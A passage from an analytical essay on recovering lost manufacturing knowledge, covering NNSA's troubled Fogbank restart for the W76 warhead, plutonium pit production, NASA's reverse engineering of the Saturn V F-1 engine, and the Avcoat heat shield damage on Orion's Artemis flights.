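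The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had known from the beginning that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. The material was difficult to make, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The only facility still standing was a small pilot plant once used to make test quantities.

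To limit the risk, NNSA planned to build the new plant early, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Staff would practise in the pilot plant during construction. NNSA would also consider developing a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant was supposed to start in March 2005. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, so the site was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the operators and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. At a late stage NNSA ordered the contractor to follow stricter ones, which meant installing equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The W76 programme manager could not settle the argument because a separate office ran the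 construction. The plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning how to make Fogbank.

The pilot plant could have made up for some of this. Staff used it from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to two other weapons, the W87 warhead and the B61 bomb. In 2004, NNSA expected the new plant to be late and paid for more work at the pilot plant. Staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, and they adjusted the process, but they did less work there than NNSA had planned.

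NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000. The Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests, and Los Alamos could not yet show by computer simulation that the substitute would perform exactly like Fogbank. These were reasonable concerns, but NNSA also relied on a poor reason, its confidence that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. The agency warned in its own review of the W87 refurbishment that such assumptions are often wrong.

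In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the laboratories and plants, and went back to the substitute. NNSA still completed the first refurbished W76 a year late, in September 2008.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on solving the production problems and $23 million on the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills. Some later accounts give a total of $92 million, but they count the money for the substitute twice. The $69 million, which excludes the cost of building the new plant, was roughly 2 per cent of the programme's cost, which NNSA then estimated at about $3.1 billion. The Navy meanwhile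 had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads, and NNSA raised its planned rate of production to catch up, which left less room for further problems.

NNSA tried and failed to replace an old plastic in the B61 bomb, then found that it did not need to. It had expected to reuse the plastic from existing bombs, but tests suggested that the material would not work under certain conditions, so NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a replacement. The test conditions came from a 1960s military requirement that people had kept without asking whether it still had a purpose, and it later emerged that the armed forces no longer used them. Strategic Command took two years longer than it should have to tell NNSA that the requirement was obsolete, and another two years passed before anyone formally changed it. NNSA went back to the original plastic, which it no longer made, and recovered enough from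 other B61s that it was taking apart.

### The impurity nobody had specified

Los Alamos published the technical explanation in 2009 in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to a passage quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret*, most of the original production staff were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. They worked in a new building that met modern health and safety standards. The process looked equivalent to the old one, but the material it produced did not meet requirements.

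The team compared the two processes and traced the difference to the cleaning of an ingredient. The modern method cleaned it more thoroughly and removed a substance that nobody had thought important. In the old plant, that substance had produced an impurity during manufacture, and the finished material needed the impurity. The original makers had relied on it without knowing, so they had never specified a minimum amount. Once the team understood this, they added the substance as a separate step and monitored the result.

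Nobody in the 1980s recognised that the impurity mattered, so this was not a tacit skill they could have passed on to an apprentice. An imperfect cleaning method kept supplying the right substance. The original team had, however, seen production failures similar to the new team's, so a veteran might have recognised the symptoms and saved some time, even without knowing the cause.

The fault also suggests that stricter procedures may not prevent such problems, since the engineers who chose a better cleaning method were doing their jobs well. The most direct way to catch the change would have been to compare the old and new versions of each step at small scale. The pilot plant existed for this kind of work, but it isn't clear from public accounts whether more time in it would have exposed this fault.

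### Had NNSA lost the recipe?

GAO wrote that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank, which NNSA denied. In questions and answers issued in August 2009 and preserved in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It attributed its problems to the difficulty of setting up any new plant to make a complex material. It conceded that retirements had complicated the task, and wrote four times that the new Fogbank was as good as the old or better.

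When production succeeded in 2008, a senior NNSA official said that people should not underestimate how hard it is to stop a process and resume it many years later (quoted in Lewis 2008). A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the department had not lost crucial skills, but that keeping experienced weapons scientists and training new ones was "an ongoing concern" (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*).

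Everyone in this argument had something at stake. NNSA needed the Navy and Congress to trust the refurbished warheads. A few years earlier it had wanted Congress to pay for a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and the difficulty of remaking old materials helped its case. Lewis, an arms-control analyst, remarked that officials had been happy to mention Fogbank when it might bring in money for the new warhead and had since gone quiet about it. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, draws the opposite lesson from the restart. It argues that NNSA only had to give the problem some priority, and that existing programmes can therefore maintain the stockpile without new designs. GAO had less at stake, but its auditors were examining management and were likely to find management problems.

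The dates are good evidence that management caused most of the delay. The plant opened about March 2006, and NNSA later said that it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. The relearning therefore took about two years, as NNSA had allowed for. Had the plant opened on time and the work gone at the same pace, staff would have had usable material around March 2007, in time for the September deadline. GAO also noticed that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the warhead. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Code Blue brought in people and money from across the weapons complex, and staff might have worked on the fault with less urgency if the plant had opened on time.

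Lost knowledge, not management, partly explains why NNSA needed two years of relearning. With fuller records and some experienced operators, the new team would have had fewer differences between the old and new plants to investigate. But nobody had ever known the detail that spoiled the batches, so it could not have been lost through retirements. It was lost when NNSA closed the old plant and cleaned the ingredient properly in the new one. NNSA's denial is therefore correct only in the narrow sense that the agency may still have had the recipe, which had never been complete.

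The Fogbank case partly confirms MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. NNSA had records, a pilot plant, the original design laboratory and a budget, yet its staff still had to do research to make something that Y-12 had once produced routinely. They ended up understanding the material better than the people who first made it, which is closer to reinvention than to copying. But fewer than ten years passed between the decision to close the plant and the decision to restart, and the rest of the weapons complex kept working throughout. Reinventing this one material took two years and a few tens of millions of dollars, which is a modest effort. A country that had closed everything would face many such problems at once, perhaps without expert staff to work on them, and that situation has never been tested.

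The Fogbank case also weakens the argument that forgetting could lead to disarmament. The sociologists expected tacit knowledge to disappear as people died, but here the main obstacle was a fact about chemistry, which competent newcomers found by investigation. Lost skills of judgement might be harder to rebuild, because nobody can find them by analysing a sample. It seems more realistic to treat the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, as Ritchie (2023) does in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. The other parts are breaking up the complex's materials, institutions and skills, and changing how people think about the weapons.

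### A reply from Los Alamos

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi that they concentrated too much on a small circle of designers. Knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialist groups, including engineers, machinists, materials scientists and the people who inspect stored warheads. Each group knows things that the others do not, and much of the work consists of the groups dealing with one another. Sims also argues that this knowledge changes as the groups take on new work. If he is right, ending tests changes what weapons staff know but does not eliminate it.

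The history since 1992 gives him a good deal of support. Instead of full tests, the laboratories now rely on computer simulation, small experiments without a nuclear explosion, inspection of ageing parts, and data from past tests. Los Alamos has also interviewed its older designers. Staff who joined after 1992 have never seen a full test of a weapon they worked on, but they have spent their careers learning how materials age, which their predecessors had less reason to study. The agency solved the Fogbank problem partly by drawing on people from several sites and from private industry.

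However, spreading knowledge across groups can also hide a fault. When one group improves a step, the group that depends on it may not know about the change, or may see no reason to object. At Oak Ridge nobody understood the connection between the cleaning and the final product. Having more specialist groups gives an organisation more ways to solve such a problem once it appears, but also more places where a detail can be missed between them.

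It is also unclear how anyone would detect a harmful change in judgement. A batch of Fogbank either meets its requirements or fails, so the new team knew that something was wrong. A designer's opinion that a small crack does not matter may go unchallenged for decades. In the early 1960s a test corrected the laboratories' mistaken confidence. Without full tests, designers have to catch each other's mistakes using the new methods, and reviewers have increasingly learned their trade in the same way as the designers they review. Sims can show that the knowledge has not vanished, but it is harder to show that the new knowledge is good enough to answer every question the old designers could. The laboratories could check this by giving younger staff problems from the testing era whose results they have not seen, and comparing their answers with the test results.

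### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

GAO has continued to use Fogbank as a warning. According to The War Zone, one of its directors, Allison Bawden, told Congress in March 2020 that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993, and she cited the W76 delay. The largest restart in the weapons complex, however, is the production of plutonium pits, which the W76 programme did not have to make.

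The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made pits for the American stockpile until 1989. Scheber (2025) describes its closure as the first of several shocks to the weapons complex. The government abruptly shut the plant for breaking regulations, in the middle of a production run of pits for the W88 warhead. Officials had chosen to stop making Fogbank, but the sudden closure of Rocky Flats left no planned last batch during which staff could train successors or correct the files.

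NNSA gave the work to Los Alamos, a research laboratory that had made pits in small numbers but never on the scale of Rocky Flats. Eighteen years after the closure, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) reported that the laboratory had produced war-reserve pits, meaning pits of the quality that the stockpile requires. The laboratory made about thirty for the W88 by 2011 and then stopped. It had recovered the ability to make pits, but not in quantity, and after 2011 it left part of that ability unused.

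Congress later required NNSA by law to make at least 10 pits in 2024, 20 in 2025, 30 in 2026 and 80 in 2030. NNSA planned to make 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It completed the first pit under this plan, for the W87-1 warhead, in October 2024, which left little chance of meeting even that year's target. It had already acknowledged that it would not reach 80 a year by 2030. In January 2023, GAO had reported that NNSA had neither a complete schedule nor a full cost estimate for the effort. GAO had found similar problems with Fogbank fourteen years earlier.

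These delays are poor evidence of forgotten skill. NNSA has had to renovate old buildings, design a new plant, satisfy safety regulators and recruit hundreds of workers, and any of these could hold up production even if every Rocky Flats machinist were still available. Between 2007 and 2011, Los Alamos made acceptable pits and then stopped, which suggests that know-how was not the only thing missing. This episode is better evidence of the lost practice that Benkard measured at Lockheed.

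The laboratories now expect their work to shift from preserving weapons towards making them. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), a collection from the Center for Global Security Research at Livermore, the heads of the three weapons laboratories wrote about adapting to new threats. The subtitle of the essay by Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, describes a move from sustaining the stockpile to modernising it. If that happens, younger staff will get the practice in design and production that MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted would disappear, but without the full tests that once exposed designers' mistakes.

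## Taking apart the Saturn V's F-1 engine

A rocket engine is easier to study than a classified material, because museums hold complete examples and engineers can publish most of what they find. By 2012, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, were reverse engineering the F-1, the engine that launched the Saturn V moon rocket, which meant working out how it was made and how it worked by studying surviving engines. They dismantled parts of two F-1s, measured them, made some replacement parts and fired one assembly on a test stand. Most of the team had been born after the last Saturn V flew.

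### A gap in NASA's experience

Rocketdyne designed the F-1 when most rocket engines produced about 120,000 pounds of thrust. According to *Houston, We Have the Engine Remnants*, from the US standards laboratory NIST, the designers first aimed for one million pounds and later raised the figure to 1.5 million. Five F-1s burning refined kerosene and liquid oxygen lifted each Saturn V off the ground. Pearlman notes in *Blast from the Past* (2013) that 65 of them flew on 13 rockets between 1967 and 1973 without a failure.

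NASA's next big engines, including the Space Shuttle's main engine and the J-2X, burned liquid hydrogen instead of kerosene. The J-2X was still in development when the Marshall team began its work. NASA said in a release, reprinted as SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), that its youngest engineers had less experience with kerosene. The wider industry still used the fuel. Rocketdyne had restarted production of a kerosene engine for the Delta rocket in 1989, after a 21-year gap, and the American Atlas V flew on a Russian one. But nobody had since built a single-chamber engine as powerful as the F-1. NASA wanted stronger boosters for its new heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and needed staff who could judge a proposal for a kerosene booster.

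### The drawings NASA is supposed to have lost

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center held the Saturn V blueprints on microfilm, Paul Shawcross of the agency's Office of Inspector General said in 2000. He was responding to the common belief that NASA had lost or destroyed them, which some people who think the moon landings were faked say it did on purpose. His remarks survive in an online discussion, *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans* (2008). Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost* (2017) adds that the Federal Archives in East Point, Georgia, held about 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, and that Rocketdyne had kept dozens of volumes of its own.

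Shawcross was in a position to know that the microfilm existed, but he did not claim that it was complete. The space historian Dwayne Day has looked through the boxes near Atlanta and visited NASA's archives in three states. In The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*, he reports finding hundreds of thousands of pages with considerable gaps, but nothing close to a full set of drawings, and he says that no full set ever existed. Much of the documentation belonged to the contractors, who did not share it with one another and had to keep it after their contracts ended only if the contracts said so. The contractors also scrapped the tooling.

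NASA's 1991 *Request for Records Disposition Authority* helps to explain the gaps. It divides Marshall's Saturn files into two lists. The first, which NASA proposed to keep permanently as historically significant, includes specifications, drawings and design reviews. The second, marked for destruction in January 1997, includes component log books, change orders, the data packages that came with finished hardware, about twenty boxes of Rocketdyne engine reports, and assembly logs for the rocket that launched Apollo 14. NASA was therefore keeping much of the record of the rocket's design but giving up much of the record of how it was actually built.

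The form authorised the destruction but does not prove that anyone carried it out. The two lists together cover roughly 2,900 boxes of about a cubic foot each, with about nine-tenths of them on the second list. That total matches the volume quoted in 2000, three years after the date for destroying the boxes. Either the boxes were still there in 2000, or the reassuring figure included boxes that had already gone.

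The popular story that the knowledge was lost is wrong about the F-1 engine and only partly right about the rest of the Saturn V. When production ended, Rocketdyne ran an F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, which produced twenty volumes on subjects such as injectors, valves and engine assembly. Its staff also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built the engines, asking which parts were difficult to make and what tricks they had learned. NASA kept several engines in storage.

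### Measuring what Rocketdyne built

The Marshall engineers began with the surviving drawings and data packages, and with an F-1 the centre had in storage. They also took parts from engine F-6049 in the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, which they chose because it was the most complete. According to the Star-Advertiser's *NASA testing vintage engine from Apollo 11 rocket*, NASA had meant to use F-6049 on Apollo 11 but withdrew it after a problem in a test firing.

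Taking an engine apart destroys some evidence, such as how the parts sat against each other, so the engineers scanned the outside of a whole engine before dismantling it, then scanned each part separately. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* cites incomplete blueprints, more than 400 major parts, and worry about putting everything back correctly as the reasons. The company sells scanning technology, so it had an interest in stressing the gaps in the drawings, but Day's account of the archives supports its claim that they were incomplete.

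The scanner used structured light. A projector between two cameras casts stripes on to a part, and the stripes appear to bend where the surface curves. Software compares the two camera views to calculate the position of each point. As Ivester explains in *Structured Light Scanning and Capabilities*, one scan records millions of points without touching the part. Engineers scan from several angles and combine the results into a three-dimensional model, which they can measure, alter or send to a machine tool.

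Rocketdyne used a similar method on a Mk-10A turbopump, a machine that forces propellant into the engine. The Mk-10A was made for the F-1A, a more powerful version of the F-1 that Rocketdyne test-fired but that never flew. *Update on Risk Reduction Activities for a Liquid Advanced Booster* (Crocker, 2017) describes how the company dismantled the pump, measured the parts as built and compared them with its database of drawings. Its engineers then used the measured shapes as well as the drawn ones to calculate how gas would flow through the turbine and how the rotor would vibrate.

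Crocker does not say how many differences they found. Even with a complete list, engineers would still have the harder job of explaining each one. A hole may be a millimetre out of place because someone on the shop floor moved it without recording the change, because a machinist made a harmless mistake, or because the metal has since warped. Scanning a second engine helps, since a difference found on both is less likely to be an accident. The reason for it may still exist only in a log book or a retired machinist's memory.

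### Firing the gas generator

The team concentrated on the gas generator, a small combustion chamber that burns some of the engine's propellant to make hot gas. The gas spins a turbine that drives the pumps. In the F-1, those pumps delivered almost three tons of propellant a second to the main chamber.

Marshall could test a gas generator in its own facilities, but not a whole F-1. Designers also often start a new engine with this part, because it largely determines the engine's size. The gas generator alone produces about 31,000 pounds of thrust, or some 2 per cent of the full engine's.

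The engineers cleaned the old parts and made the new ones they needed by selective laser melting, a form of 3D printing in which a laser fuses metal powder layer by layer. They adapted a test stand to supply kerosene to a single gas generator, and on 10 January 2013 they fired the generator for 20 seconds. By the end of that month's test series, they had fired it 11 times.

Modern instruments recorded temperatures, pressures and combustion behaviour, including data nobody had collected in the 1960s. The digital records were easier to use in computer models than the Apollo-era data. In February and March the contractors ran ten more tests at conditions meant for the F-1A, and Crocker reports that the results were consistent with the old engine's.

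These firings showed that Rocketdyne's workmanship had lasted, but not that anyone could repeat it. A better test came in September 2015, when the contractors fired a gas generator with a new injector, the part that sprays fuel and oxygen into the chamber. Rocketdyne had printed the injector's core by laser melting. The printer was too small for the whole injector, so the company made the fuel manifold separately and welded it on. The valve and chamber body were still original.

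The new injector's results matched the old one's very closely. In a company release, Space Foundation's *Dynetics and Aerojet Rocketdyne Team Performs Successful Gas Generator Test* (2015), Rocketdyne's programme manager said that printing had halved the cost of the part and cut delivery from months to weeks. The engineers got round the lost machining methods by printing the part and testing it against an original on the same stand. They compared only what they measured in short firings, so they would have missed any unrecognised advantage of the old injector that showed up only after long use.

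### What a scan leaves out

Scanning records the shape of a part's surface but not what the part is made of. After an expedition financed by Jeff Bezos recovered F-1 engines from the Atlantic, museum conservators sent some of the turbine blades to NIST, where scientists had no record of the alloy. Surface tests on one blade suggested a high-temperature, nickel-based metal, but it matched no widely known alloy of the period. The scientists had to cut open four fragments before they could conclude that the alloy was probably developed specially for the moon programme.

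Rocketdyne may not have lost the formula. Adam Creuziger, one of the scientists, thought the company might never have had to disclose it, and Rocketdyne's engineers later cast new blades good enough for a test firing. But someone with only the hardware has to destroy some of it to learn its composition, and knowing the composition is not enough to work out how to process the metal. NASA had similar trouble with Avcoat, the Apollo heat shield material.

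Skill is harder still to recover from an object. Crocker calls many components of the original thrust chamber "hand-crafted". Its wall was made of tubes that carried fuel to cool the metal. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* describes angled passages, drilled through the wall of a welded manifold, that had to line up with slots in those tubes. A scan can record where every tube and weld ended up, but not the order in which the welders worked, how they held the parts in place, or how they corrected the metal when it moved. Rocketdyne's interviews may preserve some of this. NASA and its contractors did not fire a complete F-1, and because they did not try to build another chamber of the original design, nobody knows how much of the skill they could have recovered.

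The young engineers did gain practice. Day, in *A mighty thunderous silence*, describes NASA's own F-1 work as largely a way to train them in engine design. Chris Crumbly, who managed advanced development for SLS, said such work helped make NASA's staff "smart buyers" of industry's products (NASA's *World's Most Powerful Engine Blazes Path for Space Launch System Advanced Propulsion*). That is a realistic aim because NASA buys most of its engines.

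At least one of them later built on the experience. Paul Gradl, who presented the scanning work at an industry conference in 2012, was leading NASA's efforts to 3D print rocket engines by 2025, according to NASA Spinoff's *NASA 'RAMPT' Up 3D Printed Engine Size* (2025). One career is weak evidence, and he might have taken that path anyway. NASA also held seminars with retired Apollo propulsion engineers, who could explain decisions that the team could not infer from the hardware.

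### Why the F-1B was not a copy

In October 2012 NASA awarded a team led by the Alabama company Dynetics a 30-month contract worth $73.3 million to study an advanced booster for SLS. Dynetics and its engine partner, Rocketdyne, proposed a modern engine, the F-1B, with two in each of the rocket's two boosters. They estimated that SLS could then lift 150 tonnes to low orbit, 20 tonnes more than NASA required.

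They never intended to reproduce the original. R. H. Coates, an engineer at Marshall, told the Associated Press that "This wouldn't be your daddy's F-1". Shawcross had given one reason in 2000, saying the real problem with rebuilding the Saturn V was the hundreds of thousands of parts that nobody made any more. Another reason was that an engine with so much handwork would be expensive even if the skills were available. For the F-1B, Rocketdyne planned to replace the wall of tubes with a liner machined from a single block of metal and bonded to an outer jacket, which would have made much of the old welding skill unnecessary. According to Day's *Burning thunder*, the team calculated that it could reach at least 160 tonnes by putting performance first, but chose to keep the cost down.

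Twenty years earlier, restarting the old line had looked more practical. In 1992 Rocketdyne estimated that putting the F-1A into production would cost $315 million, about 18 per cent of what the F-1 had cost to develop, both in 1991 dollars. The estimate excluded reopening the special test stands. Rocketdyne still had 248 employees with F-1 experience, and another 76 had retired but were available. To reach $15 million per engine, it assumed an order of at least 40, built at 10 to 12 a year. SLS would have used four engines per launch, so at one launch a year the line would have run at less than half that rate. Benkard's findings on forgetting at Lockheed suggest that each engine would then have taken more labour.

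Redesigning the F-1 gave up part of what made it attractive. Besides its flight record, the engine had been through 2,771 test firings, which exposed faults and let Rocketdyne correct them. Crocker argues that the F-1B would keep the benefits of that experience. That is reasonable for the overall layout and the unchanged parts, but a new chamber, a printed injector and a cast turbine manifold would have no such record. The team would have had to qualify them by running tests to show that the parts and processes met their requirements.

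NASA planned to fire the gas generator and turbopump together as the first major test of that kind, but it dropped the test when money for the booster work ran short. In early 2014 it added work on a different type of kerosene engine to the Dynetics contract. Rocketdyne had rebuilt some turbopump parts by then and drawn all the major components of the new chamber, but it had not made the chamber. SLS first flew in 2022 with solid-fuel boosters. NASA ended the F-1B for lack of money before anyone had assembled an engine, so the cancellation is not evidence that the engineers had failed to understand the original.

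## Heat shields: remaking, substituting or replacing a lost material

NASA dropped the F-1B before it flew, but the agency has sent astronauts around the Moon behind a heat shield made of Avcoat, a revived material that also protected the Apollo crews. The shield is on Orion, the capsule that SLS launches. NASA had similar trouble with two other heat shield materials. For PICA, a light carbon-based material, it found a new ingredient when the old suppliers closed. It gave up on carbon phenolic, which had protected probes to Venus and Jupiter, and developed a new material.

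An ablative heat shield protects a spacecraft by wearing away in a controlled way. A capsule returning from the Moon hits the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres a second and compresses the air in front of it, which can heat the shield's surface to more than 2,700°C. *How NASA engineered around a known Avcoat failure mode* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) explains that the surface turns into char, a carbon-rich crust that radiates most of the heat away. Below the char, heat breaks down the shield's resin, which absorbs more heat and gives off gas. The gas seeps out through pores in the char and pushes the hottest air away from the surface. If the gas cannot escape, pressure builds up beneath the char and breaks pieces off.

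### Filling 320,000 cells

Avcoat is a resin mixed with silica fibres and tiny hollow spheres that make it light. For the Apollo capsules, technicians injected it into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, according to Scientific American. The space shuttle used Avcoat in only a few places on its earliest flights, and production then stopped. NASA engineers later spent more than three years comparing eight materials for Orion's heat shield, and the manufacturer, Textron, restarted Avcoat production for the study. NASA chose Avcoat in 2009. Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that managers saw it as a well-understood material with decades of data behind it.

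Textron's staff had to relearn how to make Avcoat, Apollo's heat shield material. They fixed a fibreglass honeycomb to the shield, filled the cells one at a time with a gun, X-rayed every cell and machined the surface to shape. Engineers had to redevelop even the guns from the Apollo process, according to Stewart, Koenig and Harris in *Thermal Protection Systems Technology Transfer from Apollo and Space Shuttle*. There were 320,000 cells and the work took eight months, according to Sheridan (2014) in *Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield*. If the technicians had spent all that time filling cells, weekends included, they would have filled about 1,300 a day. The NASA specialists Venakatapathy, Cassell and colleagues later wrote in *Sustaining Mature Entry System Technologies Crucial for Future In-Situ Venus Missions* that the agency had re-created Avcoat "at enormous expense".

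Orion first flew in December 2014, without a crew. It came back at about 9 kilometres a second, roughly 80 per cent of the speed of a return from the Moon, and the shield performed within expectations. Around the time of the launch, a Textron executive told Sheridan that one advantage of the method was that the Avcoat cured into a single piece, with no seams between tiles. NASA later told Wattles that cracks had appeared during manufacture in the seams between sections of honeycomb. The material had also cured unevenly and was weaker than expected. NASA considered it "marginally acceptable" for the 2014 flight and probably unusable for a return from the Moon.

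These defects are the best evidence of lost skill in the Avcoat case, because Apollo's technicians had used the same method for 11 crewed flights with no significant heat shield problems. But Orion's shield is about 5 metres across, 22 per cent wider than Apollo's, so its area is roughly 50 per cent larger. Apollo's own technicians might have had trouble with a shield that size.

### From cells to blocks

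Managers already wanted a simpler design before the 2014 flight. Pam Melroy, a former astronaut who later became NASA's deputy administrator, told Wattles that the honeycomb was "very finicky" and that the change was "really all about producibility". NASA made the final decision in 2015, the same year Textron licensed Avcoat to Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion. Lockheed makes the material in blocks, machines them to shape and glues 186 of them to the shield's carbon-fibre skin. The space journalist Leonard David reports that, according to the company, this takes a quarter of the time.

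The new method used skills that NASA still had. Technicians at Kennedy Space Center who had spent years gluing tiles to the shuttle moved to Orion, which Stewart and colleagues say saved the cost of retraining a new workforce. The technicians also brought the shuttle's inspection methods, which used ultrasound and X-rays to find badly glued tiles, but a block could pass such an inspection and still trap gas.

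Lockheed also had experience with block designs on Mars heat shields, and had found blocks easier to make, test and fit. NASA's recent Mars rovers, however, had heat shield tiles made of PICA rather than Avcoat. Lockheed's experience was useful for planning a factory, but it could not show how gas would escape from a thick block of Avcoat.

### The char that broke off

The block shield first flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon. Orion returned on 11 December 2022 with char missing in 103 places. Some of the holes were more than an inch deep, according to a press report reproduced in *SLS Raumschiff ORION Update-74*. The public did not see photographs of the damage until May 2024, when NASA's inspector general published an audit, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024). Engineers were then still considering whether to change the shield or the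 capsule's route through the atmosphere.

Orion had returned by a "skip entry", in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose out of it, and then descended to land. This let it reach a landing site further away. Heating eased between the two dips. Heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas, but the surface was no longer hot enough to form porous char quickly. NASA concluded that most of the Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas through, so pressure rose until the material cracked and pieces of char broke away.

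Before the flight, NASA had tested for the skip in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas at a sample. The tests missed the fault because they used much higher heating rates than Orion met in flight, and at those rates the char became porous and the gas inside the material could escape. This mistake is easy to make because engineers often assume that a part which survives harsh conditions will survive milder ones.

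After the flight, investigators took about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 tests. The most useful clue was that the shield's permeable areas had not cracked. They made up about 6 per cent of its surface, according to Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team. Engineers at Ames Research Center in California then tested a block with one permeable half and one impermeable half in an arc jet, which helped confirm the explanation.

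NASA had known before the flight which areas were permeable, but it had not known that permeability was desirable. By the time it learned this, it had already installed the Artemis II shield, which had no permeable areas because the manufacturing process had changed. Much as with Fogbank, the change removed a property that the product needed but nobody had specified.

### Lost knowledge or an untested change?

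Amit Kshatriya, who ran NASA's Moon to Mars programme, told a briefing in December 2024 that many small errors had accumulated. The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024) reports that he blamed changes in Avcoat's formulation, the new shape of the blocks and a "dissolution of the understanding" since Apollo of how to make the material.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, goes further. Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, writes that Apollo's engineers already knew that solid blocks of Avcoat would crack. He says they chose the honeycomb because its cell walls would stop a crack from spreading, and that they understood the need to let gas escape. According to him, Orion's engineers had warnings of their own as well:

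- Some engineers at Johnson Space Center filed a formal dissent against the change to blocks, which managers dismissed.
- The engineer in charge of the heat shield explained in a 2015 talk how hard it would be to guarantee that blocks would never crack.
- A sample cracked and shed pieces in an arc jet test at Ames in 2019.

Camarda's account is weak evidence about the Apollo engineers, because he cites no Apollo report for the claim and was campaigning against the next flight. Kshatriya's remark does not settle the matter either, because the understanding that dissolved could have been a skill, a finding in an old report, or both. The 2019 test is better supported. Camarda says he found it in a figure in the independent review team's report. By his account, when he raised the test at a meeting in January 2026, Kshatriya did not deny it but answered that hindsight is 20/20.

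The damage on Artemis I came mainly from a process change that had not been tested under the right heating, and lost knowledge was a lesser cause. NASA and its contractors had changed the Avcoat's formulation, shape and manufacturer. Apollo never flew Avcoat in blocks, so even complete Apollo files would have contained no flight data on them. The files might have prompted someone to set a minimum permeability, which would have been enough to prevent the problem. NASA did not need them to find the cause, which it identified by experiment after improving an arc jet enough to reproduce the flight's milder heating.

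Camarda's case against blocks also has weaknesses. The permeable areas that survived Artemis I intact were made of blocks too, so the shape cannot have been the whole problem. The honeycomb he prefers had cracked during manufacture, before the 2014 flight.

### Flying the same shield again

Replacing the Artemis II shield would have taken about two years, so NASA changed the re-entry path instead. Orion would descend more steeply and rise only slightly after its first dip into the atmosphere. It would travel no more than 3,287 kilometres between entering the atmosphere and the end of the heating. This distance limit removed about half of each launch window.

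Camarda argued that this would do little good. On Artemis I, he wrote, 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first period of heating, before the skip. He also objected to NASA's computer model of the cracking, which could estimate when a crack would start but not how it would grow. Olivas conceded the model's limits but believed the crew would be safe, because the model had matched laboratory tests and reproduced the conditions that cracked the Artemis I shield. Dan Rasky, a heat shield specialist who had spent more than 30 years at NASA, sided with Camarda. Steve Scotti of NASA's Langley Research Center, who had advised the investigation, thought the crew would be safe but called the risk moderate.

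Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II and landed in the Pacific on 10 April 2026. In October, NASA (2026) reported that further analysis had confirmed the shield had performed as expected. The review found nine places where char had come off, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026).

| Flight | Form of the Avcoat | Return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
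| Apollo, 11 crewed flights | More than 360,000 honeycomb cells | Up to about 11 km a second | No significant problems |
| Orion test, 2014 | About 320,000 honeycomb cells | About 9 km a second | Within expectations, after cracks and uneven curing in manufacture |
| Artemis I, 2022 | 186 blocks, about 6% of the area permeable | About 11 km a second, with a skip | Char lost in 103 places |
| Artemis II, 2026 | 186 blocks, none of the area permeable | About 11 km a second, with a slight rise | Char lost in 9 places |

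The Artemis II shield was less permeable than the one before it, which should have made the damage worse, so the improvement very probably came from the new route. Camarda had predicted that a new route would do little good, in which case the shield should have come back with dozens of holes. A single flight cannot show how much margin was left, though, and Camarda had expected the crew to return safely. He was more afraid that NASA would treat a safe landing as proof that it makes good decisions. Olivas, who supported the flight, agreed that organisations sometimes mistake luck for competence.

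For Artemis III, NASA has changed how much Avcoat goes into each mould, to make the blocks evenly permeable. The new blocks are again a different product from the one that last flew, and NASA has had to qualify them.

### PICA and its disappearing rayon

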